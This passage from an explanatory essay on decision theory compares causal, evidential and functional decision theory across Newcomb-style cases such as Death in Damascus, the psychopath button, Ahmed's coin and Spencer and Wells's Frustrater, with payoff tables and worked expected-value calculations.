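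The practical version does give the agent some sensible ways to test a supposed predictor:

- Check its record, and run randomised trials to see whether it tracks people's decisions or only some trait that goes with them. For instance, an investigator could persuade a random half of a group of Scots to take both boxes. A predictor who goes by nationality would keep predicting one box for them.
- Try a wide range of cases, looking especially for ones where the prediction and the choice come apart.
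- Be more sceptical of bigger claims. Someone who claims to see the future needs much better evidence than someone who claims to read intentions.

A follower of EDT would want to run the same tests, since they also show whether the predictor's record applies to her.

### Predictions that the agent hears about

So far the agent hasn't known what the predictor predicted. If the predictor tells her, she can try to prove it wrong. In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a sufficiently determined person could do this without being told. If she had the same information and computing power as the predictor, she could work out its prediction and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed that both could finish their calculations. Each has to work through the other's reasoning, so they may not both have enough time. She doesn't need to do this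 calculation if the predictor announces its prediction.

Making both of Newcomb's boxes transparent has the same effect as announcing the prediction. Neal notes that some people would then be impossible to predict correctly:

| What she does | If the million is there (one box predicted) | If it isn't (two boxes predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
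| Always takes both | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
| Takes one if she sees the million, otherwise both | Prediction right | Prediction right |
| Takes both if she sees the million, otherwise one | Prediction wrong | Prediction wrong |

No predictor, however powerful, can be right about the woman in the last row. So a predictor that announces its predictions can have a near-perfect record only if it rarely meets people like her or keeps quiet when it does. When the million is missing, she defies the prediction by taking only the empty box, and she gives up $1,000. Someone who hates being predictable might accept that loss. Similarly, a kidnapper who tells his victim that he knows she will give in may provoke her to refuse.

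An announcement also removes the evidence her choice would have provided about what is in the boxes. She can already see their contents, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. FDT still recommends taking only one. Such disagreements are sharpest in Bomb, MacAskill's case in which the predictor leaves a note about where it has put a bomb.

If Levi is right in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, an agent can hear a prediction of her choice but can't be certain that it is true until she has made up her mind. In *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) derives similar restrictions from a principle that forbids some circular reasoning about one's own choices. He compares this principle to those that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid logical paradoxes.

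### Foreseeing a choice and responding to it

An extortionist's predictive accuracy is different from his execution reliability, which is how dependably he punishes those who refuse and spares those who pay. If he keeps his word with probability r, the moviegoer should pay when 2r − 1 is more than 1%, the demand divided by the price of a windshield. Similarly, EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor's accuracy R makes 2R − 1 more than 0.1%, the small prize divided by the large one. Only the first calculation is valid under CDT, because only the extortionist responds to what the agent actually does.

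Newcomb's predictor needs some execution reliability too. If it is 99% accurate but fails to put the million in the box half the times it predicts one-boxing, one-boxers find the money 49.5% of the time and two-boxers 0.5% of the time. Under EDT, this reduces the value of taking one box from $990,000 to $495,000, which is still far more than the $6,000 for taking both.

An extortionist can predict well without reliably carrying out his threats, and vice versa. If he picks cars at random but always smashes the windshield when the owner refuses, the moviegoer should pay him the $10, even though he has no skill as a predictor. If he can tell exactly who will pay but would never break anything, she should refuse. His accuracy as a predictor affects whether he approaches her, so it matters most to someone who can commit to a response before he chooses his victims.

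## Choices that undermine themselves, and a price on tossing a coin

If a follower of CDT notices that she is about to take both of Newcomb's boxes, she has no reason to change her mind, because taking both causally dominates taking one. But as soon as the woman with two boxes and a $10 fine leans towards the left-hand box, she has evidence that the man put the invoice there, so the right-hand box looks better. If she then leans towards the right-hand box, the left-hand one looks better. This is decision instability, in which leaning towards an option is evidence that another would be better.

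### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from an old story that Gibbard and Harper retold. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, but Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death works from an appointment book based on very reliable predictions made weeks ago, and that he can't now change it. The man knows this. He will die if he is in the city where Death has an appointment with him, and live if he is in the other. He has no third option, because if he refuses to choose, or is still thinking when the last camel leaves, he will be in Damascus.

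Suppose that life is worth 100 to him and death 0, and that Death's predictive accuracy is 99% for both cities.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

Under EDT, the man supposes that he is in one city and asks how likely Death is to be in the other. The probability is 1% for either city, so each option is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. He is indifferent between them, however strongly he leans towards one.

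Under CDT, he needs to know how likely it is that Death is in Aleppo, which depends on where he thinks he will go. If he is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death is there is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892.

- Going to Aleppo: 0.108 × 100 = 10.8
- Staying in Damascus: 0.892 × 100 = 89.2

Under CDT, he should therefore stay. If he accepts this and becomes 90% sure that he will stay, the two figures swap, and CDT now implies that he should go to Aleppo. If he accepts that too and becomes 90% sure that he will go, the figures swap back, and he should stay.

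A small travel cost ends EDT's indifference. In a version from Levinstein and Soares, fleeing costs $1, and followers of EDT and FDT both stay in Damascus because they expect to die in either city and would rather not pay for the journey. A follower of CDT still wavers between the two cities.

### Options that survive being chosen

An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has decided on it, no other option has a higher expected utility. The idea comes from Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT. Khan (2023) explains in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Jeffrey wanted the agent to judge her options as she expects to judge them once she has decided.

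Taking both of Newcomb's boxes is ratifiable, but taking only one is not. A woman who has settled on one box is nearly sure that it is full, and she would gain by also taking the $1,000 in the other. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable. If the man supposes he has decided on Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 1 under CDT and Damascus is worth 99. If rational choices must be ratifiable, he has no rational choice. Some philosophers conclude that the requirement is too strong. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), for instance, holds that an option in such a case can be rational without being ratifiable.

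Jeffrey hoped that self-knowledge would make EDT agree with CDT. If the agent already knows what her beliefs and desires incline her to do, the act itself may give her no further evidence about the prediction. In Simon Huttegger's version of this idea, an EDT agent who deliberates long enough takes both of Newcomb's boxes. Khan applied the same method to Death in Damascus with a travel cost and found that it does not reliably make the theories agree. Where the agent's deliberation ends depends on exactly how the link between act and prediction weakens as she thinks.

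### Deliberating until the options tie

Brian Skyrms proposed a model in which deliberation takes time and the agent learns from it. At each step, she calculates what her options are worth and becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose the better one. She then revises her beliefs about the prediction and calculates again.

The model doesn't fix how far the man's confidence should shift at each step, as long as he doesn't become certain at once. Suppose it shifts towards the better city by a quarter of a percentage point for every point of that city's advantage. He starts 90% sure of going to Aleppo. Damascus is then better by 78.4 points, so his confidence shifts 19.6 percentage points towards Damascus, leaving him 70.4% sure of Aleppo. The table shows his first four steps and the probability he is approaching.

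| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | CDT value of Aleppo | CDT value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 10.8 | 89.2 |
| 70.4% | 70.0% | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| 60.4% | 60.2% | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| 55.3% | 55.2% | 44.8 | 55.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The equilibrium is at 50%, where the cities tie and he has no reason to move either way. He would approach it from the other side if he had started out leaning towards Damascus. If he moved a whole percentage point for every point of difference, he would swing from 90% to about 12%, then back to 87%, and settle only slowly. When fleeing costs $1 and life is worth $1,000, Levinstein and Soares find that the equilibrium shifts to a credence of 50.05% in staying.

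Causal decision theorists disagree about the role of the equilibrium. Frank Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational person would be in it from the start, so the loop only serves to show that the equilibrium exists. James Joyce thinks that a rational person has to reach it before she acts, because each calculation gives her free, relevant information about what she is likely to do, and she shouldn't decide while ignoring such information. Once she reaches the equilibrium, Joyce thinks she may pick either city.

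Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, rejects both requirements. On his "unadorned" CDT, the agent should do whatever has the highest expected utility given her beliefs when she acts, whether or not those beliefs are in equilibrium. Suppose the camel driver demands an answer when the man is 70.4% sure that he will go to Aleppo. According to Armendt, the man should stay in Damascus. If nobody had hurried him, he could have gone on thinking and ended with a tie. Armendt sees nothing wrong with the advice changing because the man's beliefs change.

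The three accounts differ less in practice than this suggests. Joyce would allow an agent to stop deliberating early when continuing would take too much time or effort, and the exact equilibrium is hard to find in complicated cases. Armendt therefore suggests a rule of thumb that all three accounts can accept: an agent who recognises that her options will end up tied should just pick one.

The man will almost certainly die in whichever city he picks. CDT values each city at 50 because he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either one. But he is also 99% sure that Death will be in the city he ends up in. These beliefs are consistent because he doesn't yet know which city that will be.

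### The psychopath button

In Death in Damascus, the two options are equally dangerous. Andy Egan (2007) described a case in which one option is to do nothing. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that the outcomes have the following utilities, and that 95% of people who press the button are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who don't.

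| | He is a psychopath | He isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Under EDT, pressing is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85, so he does nothing. Under CDT, it is worth 10 − 100p, where p is his credence that he is a psychopath. If he initially thinks there is only a 2% chance that he will press, p is about 3% and pressing is worth about 7, so CDT favours pressing. Egan thought this plainly wrong because he considered it irrational to choose an option that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

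Armendt replies to a similar case of Egan's, in which a would-be assassin may have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. His reply also applies to the button case. Egan takes advice that was right for the man's early beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. Once the man is inclined to press, he has evidence that he is a psychopath, and under CDT he should then not press. The intuition that he should do nothing comes from following his reasoning for only one step. At the next step, he would notice that people who do nothing are rarely psychopaths, which makes pressing look attractive again.

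Schwarz also denies that a rational person should press under CDT. On his account, the person remains undecided, and unsure whether he is a psychopath. With these numbers, the two options tie when p is 10%, which happens when the person's credence that he will press is about 9.6%.

Other replies compare the button with Newcomb's problem. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, for instance, appeals to what causal decision theorists are already committed to in that problem. Even Ahmed (2010), an opponent of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against it. The comparison has some force, because someone who takes both boxes has already decided to ignore what her choice reveals about things she can't change, and whether the man is a psychopath is one of those things.

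These replies show that CDT doesn't simply tell the man to press, but they don't show that it tells him not to. At the equilibrium, pressing is as good as doing nothing, and on Joyce's view he may pick either. If he presses with a probability of 9.6%, his expected payoff is about −8, whereas he would get 0 by always doing nothing. Levinstein and Soares make this kind of objection about the assassin, though they think CDT comes close to the right answer about the button. Unadorned CDT even tells the man to press if he has to act while he is still 98% sure that he won't. Having to act before he finishes deliberating could therefore kill someone, whereas it makes no difference to the traveller's chances in Damascus.

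### Tossing a coin

Death can foresee the traveller's choice, so the traveller might try to make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin. Suppose Death can't foresee how the coin will land, and the traveller will go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Whichever city Death waits in, the traveller has an even chance of being in the other city.

Tossing the coin is therefore worth 50 under EDT, compared with 1 for either city, so a follower of EDT will toss it. It is also worth 50 under CDT. At the equilibrium each city is worth the same, so a follower of CDT may toss the coin but doesn't have to. Tossing is also ratifiable, as William Harper pointed out. If the man has decided to toss, he has no reason to think Death is in one city rather than the other, so neither city is better than the coin.

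A predictor couldn't keep a near-perfect record if many people chose by tossing a coin. Nozick dealt with this difficulty in a footnote to his paper on Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will randomise her choice. Tossing a coin is a way of declining to choose, and Nozick's proviso penalises it.

If the predictor foresees coin-tossing with 99% accuracy, tossing a coin to choose between one box and both has an EDT value of 0.01 × $1,000,500 + 0.99 × $500 = $10,500. That is less than the $11,000 for taking both boxes and the $990,000 for taking one. The proviso doesn't change CDT's ranking, because the box is already full or empty when the agent tosses the coin, and in either case tossing is worth $500 less than taking both boxes.

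Paul Weirich imagined a different penalty, which Armendt describes. If the traveller tosses a coin, Death finds out, abandons his appointment and hunts the traveller down wherever he is. This Death responds to the toss itself, so tossing causes the traveller's death. If Death never fails, tossing is worth 0 under both theories. CDT then rejects it because at least one city is always worth 50 or more.

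### An unpredictable coin for sale

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) describes a case in which randomising carries no penalty but costs a small fee. A merchant in Damascus offers to sell the traveller the result of a fair coin toss. Death can foresee whether the traveller will accept, but not how the coin will land.

Suppose the fee is worth 1 to him. Under EDT:

- Aleppo: 0.01 × 100 = 1
- Damascus: 0.01 × 100 = 1
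- Buying the coin: 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49

Under CDT, where x is his credence that Death is in Aleppo:

- Aleppo: 100 × (1 − x)
- Damascus: 100 × x
- Buying the coin: 0.5 × 100 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × 100 × x − 1 = 49

The values of the two cities always add up to 100, so at least one of them is worth 50 or more. A follower of CDT therefore never buys the coin, whatever he believes about Death and however small the fee. Deliberating for longer doesn't change this. If he were certain that he would buy the coin, he would think Death equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo would then be worth 50, which is more than the 49 he would expect from buying the coin.

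Ahmed takes this as a refutation of CDT. People who buy the coin survive about half the time, and people who choose a city for themselves nearly always die. Levinstein and Soares can hardly believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would turn the coin down. A follower of FDT buys it, because she supposes that Death's prediction would match whichever city her decision procedure settled on. (Spencer and Wells's Frustrater has a similar structure, with an envelope of cash in place of the coin.)

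In a 2018 reply quoted in *Frustration and Delay*, Joyce said that buying the coin would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have". The man at the equilibrium is 50% confident that going to Aleppo would certainly save him and 50% confident that it would certainly kill him. If he uses the coin, he is certain that his chance of survival is 50%. Unless he dislikes one kind of uncertainty more than the other, the two gambles are equally good, and going to Aleppo is free.

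An evidential decision theorist will object that the man does not take himself to have an even chance of survival, because he is 99% sure that he will die if he chooses for himself. Joyce's 50% is the man's credence that Death isn't in Aleppo before he has any news about whether he will go there. Insisting on that figure assumes CDT, and insisting on the 1% chance of survival assumes EDT, so this dispute repeats the one over Newcomb's problem.

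### A free $1,000

Ahmed answers with another case, intended to show that Joyce's reply can't protect CDT in general. *Frustration and Delay* describes two closed boxes, A and B, one of which contains $1,000,000. The agent can take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. The experimenters have already used a brain scan to predict which box she will eventually take, and have put the million in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 neither affects nor gives evidence about which box she takes or where the million is.

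It seems obvious that she should accept. But suppose the scan is 99% accurate:

- Take A now: $1,000,000 × her credence that the money is in A
- Take B now: $1,000,000 × her credence that the money is in B
- Accept $1,000 and choose later: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

One of the first two is always worth at least $500,000, so under CDT she should refuse the $1,000. The same holds for any accuracy above 50.1%. This is because CDT treats a present choice differently from a later one. She doesn't count taking a box now as evidence about where the money is, but she treats a later choice as one more thing to predict, and she predicts that she will take the empty box.

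According to *Frustration and Delay*, accepting the $1,000 and then taking whichever box now looks better to her isn't one of her present options, because she can't bind her later self. Hedden's professor similarly declined to write an article because he expected to put it off. But he avoided letting people down by declining, while she avoids no harm by refusing the $1,000.

By Joyce's own standard, the gambles the agent will face in five minutes are as good as the ones she faces now. She would therefore be giving up $1,000 for something she would have had anyway. This is a strong argument against CDT, though it leaves open whether Joyce was right about the coin. It seems harder to dismiss than the argument about the coin, since a causal decision theorist can't object that the agent is paying for a useless service.

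### Whether Death could foresee a tie-break

Another way to defend CDT is to question whether the coin story makes sense. In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that its author made public in 2025, Lu (2018) begins by asking why the traveller can't toss his own coin. If he can randomise for free, CDT is right that he shouldn't pay. The story must therefore assume that he can't, or that Death would foresee the result.

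But at the equilibrium, the man doesn't know which city he will pick, and he has no reason to pick one over the other. Lu doubts that Death could know this either. Death might fit statistical models to the man's past behaviour, but the man has never been in a situation like this. Or Death might simulate his reasoning step by step, but the simulation would reach the same tie and stop.

This isn't conclusive. The tie-break may seem random to the man and still have a cause that Death can detect, such as a habit of favouring the first city that comes to mind. Levinstein and Soares make this kind of assumption when they let the agent toss a mental coin that Death can predict, though she can find no pattern in how it falls.

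In a blog post that is also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz shows how much depends on what Death can foresee. With life worth 100, a fee of 1 and a Death who is otherwise infallible, followers of the two theories do as follows on average:

| Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 50 | 49 |
| Only the coin | 50 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 49 |
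| Both | 0 | 0 |

Followers of EDT do worse in the first two cases, because they either pay for a coin they don't need or go straight to a city where Death is waiting. Schwarz argues that CDT may not recommend indecision in the third case, which is Ahmed's. If Death can foresee how the man will break the tie, staying undecided is nearly certain to kill him, and either city looks better. He then has no equilibrium. Lu's calculation finds one at an even split between the cities, but it requires only that the options he might take are equally good, and doesn't count indecision as worse than them.

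Schwarz, who favours CDT, admits that this is awkward. CDT may not recommend any option, or it may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. Under such a rule, deciding to buy the coin would be the best of these states by the most natural measure. But Schwarz also considers a case where the merchant's fee is the man's arms. EDT could still recommend paying, even though, if the man were sure he would pay, riding straight to Aleppo instead would give him an even chance of surviving with his arms.

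Lu thinks the intuition in favour of buying comes from confusing two situations, which he illustrates with a penalty kick. A goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by reading small movements of the kicker's body. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar on her hand. If the goalkeeper watches her until she kicks, she should use it, because it removes his advantage. Lu thinks she shouldn't use it if the goalkeeper picks a side as soon as she walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, because nothing she does after that can change which way he will dive. Death's appointment is fixed in the same way.

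Not everyone will share this intuition about the second goalkeeper. He still saves 99% of ordinary penalties with his eyes shut, while kickers who use the gadget score half the time. Lu accepts that followers of CDT will do badly against such opponents, but attributes this to the poor options they were given. An evidential decision theorist would reply that the gadget was one of those options and they chose not to use it.

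## A safe way out that causal decision theory rejects

A traveller who buys the merchant's coin still dies half the time. Spencer and Wells describe a case, the Frustrater, in which the safe option has a certain result. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope holds $40, and the boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, divided up the $100 yesterday according to what it expected her to take:

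| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

People who take a box nearly always find it empty. Spencer and Wells think the agent is rationally required to take the envelope. They assume that she can't choose between the boxes at random, or that the Frustrater punishes anyone who does. Otherwise an unpredictable coin toss would be worth $50, and she would have no reason to take the envelope.

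Subtracting $100 from every payoff doesn't change what either theory recommends, and it shows that this is a penalised refusal. She now pays a $60 fine if she declines both boxes. If she takes one, she loses $100 if the Frustrater foresaw it, $50 if it expected her to decline, and nothing if it expected her to take the other box.

The woman with two boxes and a $10 fine has almost the same problem. If we add $100 to each of her payoffs and then halve the results, one box holds $100, the other holds nothing, and paying the fine leaves her with $45.

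### Where the theories disagree

Let p, q and r be the agent's credences that the Frustrater expected A, B and the envelope. The CDT values are:

- Box A: 100q + 50r
- Box B: 100p + 50r
- Envelope: 40

The two boxes' values add up to 100 × (p + q + r) = 100, so at least one box is worth 50 or more. A follower of CDT therefore never takes the envelope, whatever she believes about the prediction.

EDT's recommendation depends on the predictive accuracy, a. Suppose that whenever the Frustrater fails to foresee which box someone takes, the $100 is in that box. Under EDT a box is then worth 100(1 − a), and she should take the envelope if it holds more than that. At 90% accuracy a box is worth $10. (If the Frustrater expected the envelope in half of these failures, a box is worth only $7.50.)

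The theories are therefore sure to disagree when the envelope holds more than 100(1 − a) but less than $50. With a = 0.9:

| In the envelope | Equivalent fine | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 | More than $90 | A box | A box |
| $10 to $50 | $50 to $90 | Envelope | A box |
| More than $50 | Less than $50 | Envelope | Depends on her credences |

At $10, EDT is indifferent. At $50, CDT allows the envelope if the boxes are tied. If the envelope holds $60, a follower of CDT takes it when she thinks the boxes are equally good. But if she is nearly sure that she will take A, she values B at about $90 and prefers it to the envelope. The range of disagreement narrows to between $40 and $50 at 60% accuracy, and disappears at 50%.

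The woman's boxes are worth $0 in total, so under CDT she should take one rather than pay even a small fine. Under EDT, if the man is 90% accurate, she should pay any fine of less than $80.

Refusing can even be free. Neal describes a case from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or walk away at no cost, and the seller has put $3 in each box he predicted she wouldn't buy. At least one box always holds $3, so at least one has an expected value of $1.50 or more under CDT. That exceeds the price, so a follower of CDT buys it. If the seller is 90% accurate, the buyer finds $3 a tenth of the time and loses an average of 70 cents per purchase.

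Spencer and Wells also suggest an everyday version without a predictor. A commuter can take either of two highways or a ferry, and thinks other commuters reason as he does, so whichever highway he picks is probably the jammed one. They suppose that the clear highway is only slightly faster than the ferry and the jammed one much slower. But if every minute matters equally, the ferry is then better than the average of the two highways, so a follower of CDT who is undecided between the highways will take the ferry. The case does work if the journey takes 20 minutes on the clear highway, 80 on the jammed one and 55 by ferry, because the highways then average 50 minutes and CDT always favours one of them over the ferry.

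### What can guide a choice

Spencer and Wells reject CDT's recommendation here but still endorse taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They explain the difference by arguing that a reason for choosing must be one the agent can follow.

They imagine a firefighter who calculates the CDT value of entering a building by each of three doors, writes the values on a card and loses it. She remembers that the middle door's value is 9 and that one of the other doors has a value of 0 and the other 10, but not which. She has no time to calculate again. She should use the middle door, even though one of the others has a higher CDT value, because she can't tell which one does.

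The agent facing the Frustrater has a different difficulty, because she can work out which box has the higher CDT value, but her decision is as unstable as the traveller's in Death in Damascus. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, calls CDT's permissions in such cases "fickle", because they lapse once she becomes confident that she will act on them. So she can't know both which box she will take and that it has the higher CDT value.

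Spencer and Wells therefore say that a quantity can guide a choice only if there is an option that the agent can know maximises it, and could still know this on the supposition that she chooses that option. They call this stable access. In one of their examples, there are four boxes in a row, and she can see $9 in each of the middle two. The boxes at the ends are closed, and one holds $10 while the other is empty. The predictor put the $10 at the right end if it expected her to choose from the left half of the row, and at the left end if it expected her to choose from the right half. She is confident that she will take the $9 on the left, so she knows that the $10 is at the far right. But if she decided to take the box on the far right, she would no longer know this. Spencer and Wells think she should take one of the $9 boxes, even though she knows which box is best.

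In Newcomb's problem, the agent's knowledge of which option is better is stable. She doesn't know how much she would get by taking both boxes, but she knows it is $1,000 more than she would get by taking only the opaque one, and she still knows this after deciding to take both. Spencer and Wells hold that an agent with stable access to which option would actually turn out best must choose that option. Their argument for two-boxing rests on this principle and assumes neither CDT nor the principle that causally dominated options are irrational.

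They can't use that principle because they think another case, the Semi-Frustrater, refutes it. In that case, an agent chooses a white box or a black box by pressing one of two buttons. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose. She gets an extra $5 if she presses with her right hand. But the predictor has scanned only half of her brain, so its prediction is 90% accurate if she uses her right hand and 50% accurate if she uses her left.

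- Right hand, either button: 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 under EDT
- Left hand, either button: 0.5 × $100 = $50 under EDT

Pressing a button with her right hand always pays the agent $5 more than pressing the same button with her left, so the right-handed press causally dominates the left-handed one. Spencer and Wells nevertheless think she must use her left hand.

One-boxers might complain that they too end up richer by choosing a dominated option. Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that hold over $1,000,000, while two-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that hold $1,000. In the Semi-Frustrater every room holds $105, so left-handers do better because of their choices, not because the predictor gave them more. The same is true of envelope-takers in the Frustrater, where every room holds $140. People who take an empty box do worse than those who take the envelope,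 even though they could have had $100 from the other box and the envelope-takers could have had only $50 from either box.

The guidance principle explains why the agent may ignore CDT in the Frustrater, but not why she should take the envelope. To justify that choice, she needs some other quantity to maximise.

### Risk aversion

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that people are drawn to the envelope because they dislike risk, and that CDT can allow for this. Ordinary expected utility lets a person value her second $100 less than her first, but doesn't let her be cautious about utility itself. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows this caution. The agent starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r describes her attitude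 to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Solomon uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to the better outcomes.

Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that the Frustrater expected the envelope and 0.25 that it expected each box, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

- A box, ordinary CDT: 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 50
- A box, risk-weighted CDT: 0 + 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25
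- The envelope, either way: 40

A risk-averse follower of CDT with these credences takes the envelope. According to Solomon, causal decision theorists who think this kind of caution is rational can adopt the risk-weighted theory, and those who think it irrational can dismiss the intuition about the envelope, as they already dismiss other cautious preferences. For example, many people prefer 1 unit of utility for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 2 units, an 89% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of 2 units to an 11% chance of 1. Ordinary expected utility theory doesn't permit both preferences, but the risk-weighted theory does when r(p) = p².

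The same function changes CDT's initial advice about the psychopath button. In Solomon's version, death is worth −1,000, a world without psychopaths is worth 100, and the man is 95% sure he isn't one. Pressing is worth 45 under ordinary CDT, but −1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 = −7.25 under the risk-weighted theory, so he should do nothing.

Risk-weighted CDT doesn't always favour the envelope. The surer the agent is that the Frustrater expected her to take it, the surer she is that each box holds $50. If r(p) = p² and she thinks the two boxes are equally likely to have been predicted, a box becomes the better choice once she is more than about 77% confident that the Frustrater predicted the envelope. If she deliberates until her options tie, and the Frustrater is 90% accurate, she ends up about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. Solomon accepts that she may then take it but doesn't have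 to. An argument that everyone must take the envelope, whatever their attitude to risk, would have to appeal to how badly box-takers usually do, and causal decision theorists already reject that kind of reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

But risk aversion can't explain the intuition about the Semi-Frustrater. Using the right hand adds $5 to both the good and the bad outcome without changing their causal probabilities, so it also raises the risk-weighted value by 5. Anyone who thinks the agent should use her left hand must have another reason, and that reason probably applies to the envelope too.

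### Evidence too thin for a credence

Borchert (2023) argues in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* that CDT gives no recommendation in this case, and so doesn't reject the envelope. To calculate a box's CDT value, the agent needs a credence about what the Frustrater predicted. She may be able to learn from the Frustrater's record how likely it is to have predicted A if she takes A, but not how likely it is to have predicted A overall. Borchert compares a bag containing an unknown number of coloured balls. Exactly three are blue, and one of those three has a red spot. Someone who draws a ball should be 1/3 confident that it has a red spot if it is blue, but has no basis for any particular unconditional credence that it has a red spot.

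No single box is better than the envelope for every credence she might have. Box A is better for some credences and box B for others. This answers the natural objection that it doesn't matter which credence is correct, because CDT rejects the envelope for all of them. Suppose a middle box holds $9, and one of the boxes beside it holds $10 and the other nothing. One of the outer boxes is certainly better than the middle one, but it doesn't follow that she shouldn't take the $9. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes is better for every credence, so Borchert's causal decision theorist can still recommend it.

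She could then add a rule for choosing without precise credences. One such rule compares each option's lowest CDT value across the credences she considers reasonable. That value is $40 for the envelope and could be as low as $0 for a box, so she takes the envelope. But among other problems, this rule sometimes requires people to turn down free information. Isaac Levi's rule, which permits any option that is best on at least one reasonable credence, never permits the envelope.

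She might base her credence about the prediction on what she thinks she will do. Borchert objects that she would then treat the fact that she will probably take A as a reason to take B. Joyce replies that her inclinations are only evidence of where the money is.

Statistics about other people might also supply the missing credence. Suppose the Frustrater is 90% accurate and has predicted that 40% of people will take A, 40% will take B and 20% will take the envelope. Someone who thinks she is typical can adopt those figures before considering her own inclinations. Each box then has a CDT value of $50, so CDT rejects the envelope, yet the envelope seems just as attractive as before. Her credences will change once she leans towards a box, as Borchert could point out, but causal decision theorists already had to explain that instability, and they can no longer appeal to how little evidence she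 has.

### Theories between CDT and EDT

A decision theorist who wants both two-boxing and the envelope could recommend the ratifiable option with the highest EDT value or, if no option is ratifiable, the option with the highest EDT value overall. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent has decided on it. This rule gives two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In the Frustrater, nothing is ratifiable, because even someone who has settled on the envelope expects $50 in each box, so the rule gives the envelope, which has the highest EDT value.

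Spencer and Wells reject this rule because of a case from Brian Skyrms with three shells, J, K and L. If the predictor expected J, there is $1 under J and nothing under the others. If it expected K or L, there is $9 under the shell it expected, $10 under the other and nothing under J. Only J is ratifiable, so the rule requires everybody to take J. But someone who is confident that she won't take J thinks there is nothing under it.

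Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, compares options in pairs. For each one, the agent supposes that she has chosen it and asks how much better it would then be than the other. She prefers the option with the better answer. In Newcomb's problem the answers are +$1,000 for taking both boxes and −$1,000 for taking one. In the Frustrater, with a perfect predictor:

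- If she takes a box, it is empty and she would have done $40 better with the envelope: −$40
- If she takes the envelope, each box holds $50 and she would have done $10 better with either: −$10

The envelope's answer is less bad, so she takes it. (When preferences between pairs would form a cycle, Gallow has her drop the weakest.)

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, moves from CDT towards EDT in steps. Under CDT, the states settle everything up to the moment of choice, including what is in the boxes. If no option would remain best once chosen, the agent uses states that settle slightly less of the past, and repeats this until some option would. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes meets this condition at the first step, so she takes both. In the Frustrater, she has to use states that settle only what happened before the prediction. These states don't settle where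 the money is, so she values each box according to how likely the Frustrater is to foresee her taking it. Each box is then worth almost nothing, and the envelope remains best once chosen.

Spencer justifies this by arguing that the agent should use the best measure that can guide her. In a simulation of 15,000 random decision problems, measures that used less of the past scored worse, and EDT came last with about 96% of CDT's score. But Spencer scored each measure by the CDT value of the options it picked, so a follower of EDT has no reason to accept the ranking.

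Spencer rejects the simpler theory of switching straight to EDT whenever CDT is unstable, because of a more elaborate version of the Semi-Frustrater. Using the right hand still earns $5, but either of two assistants may have made the prediction, one of them 90% accurate and the other no better than chance. An earlier predictor assigned the agent the accurate assistant if it expected her to use her right hand. Using her left hand would be evidence that she has the less accurate assistant, but wouldn't cause her to have it. Spencer therefore thinks she should use her right hand, and the stepwise theory recommends this too. Awkwardly, it recommends the left hand if the assistants made their predictions first.

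### The Newcomb Frustrater

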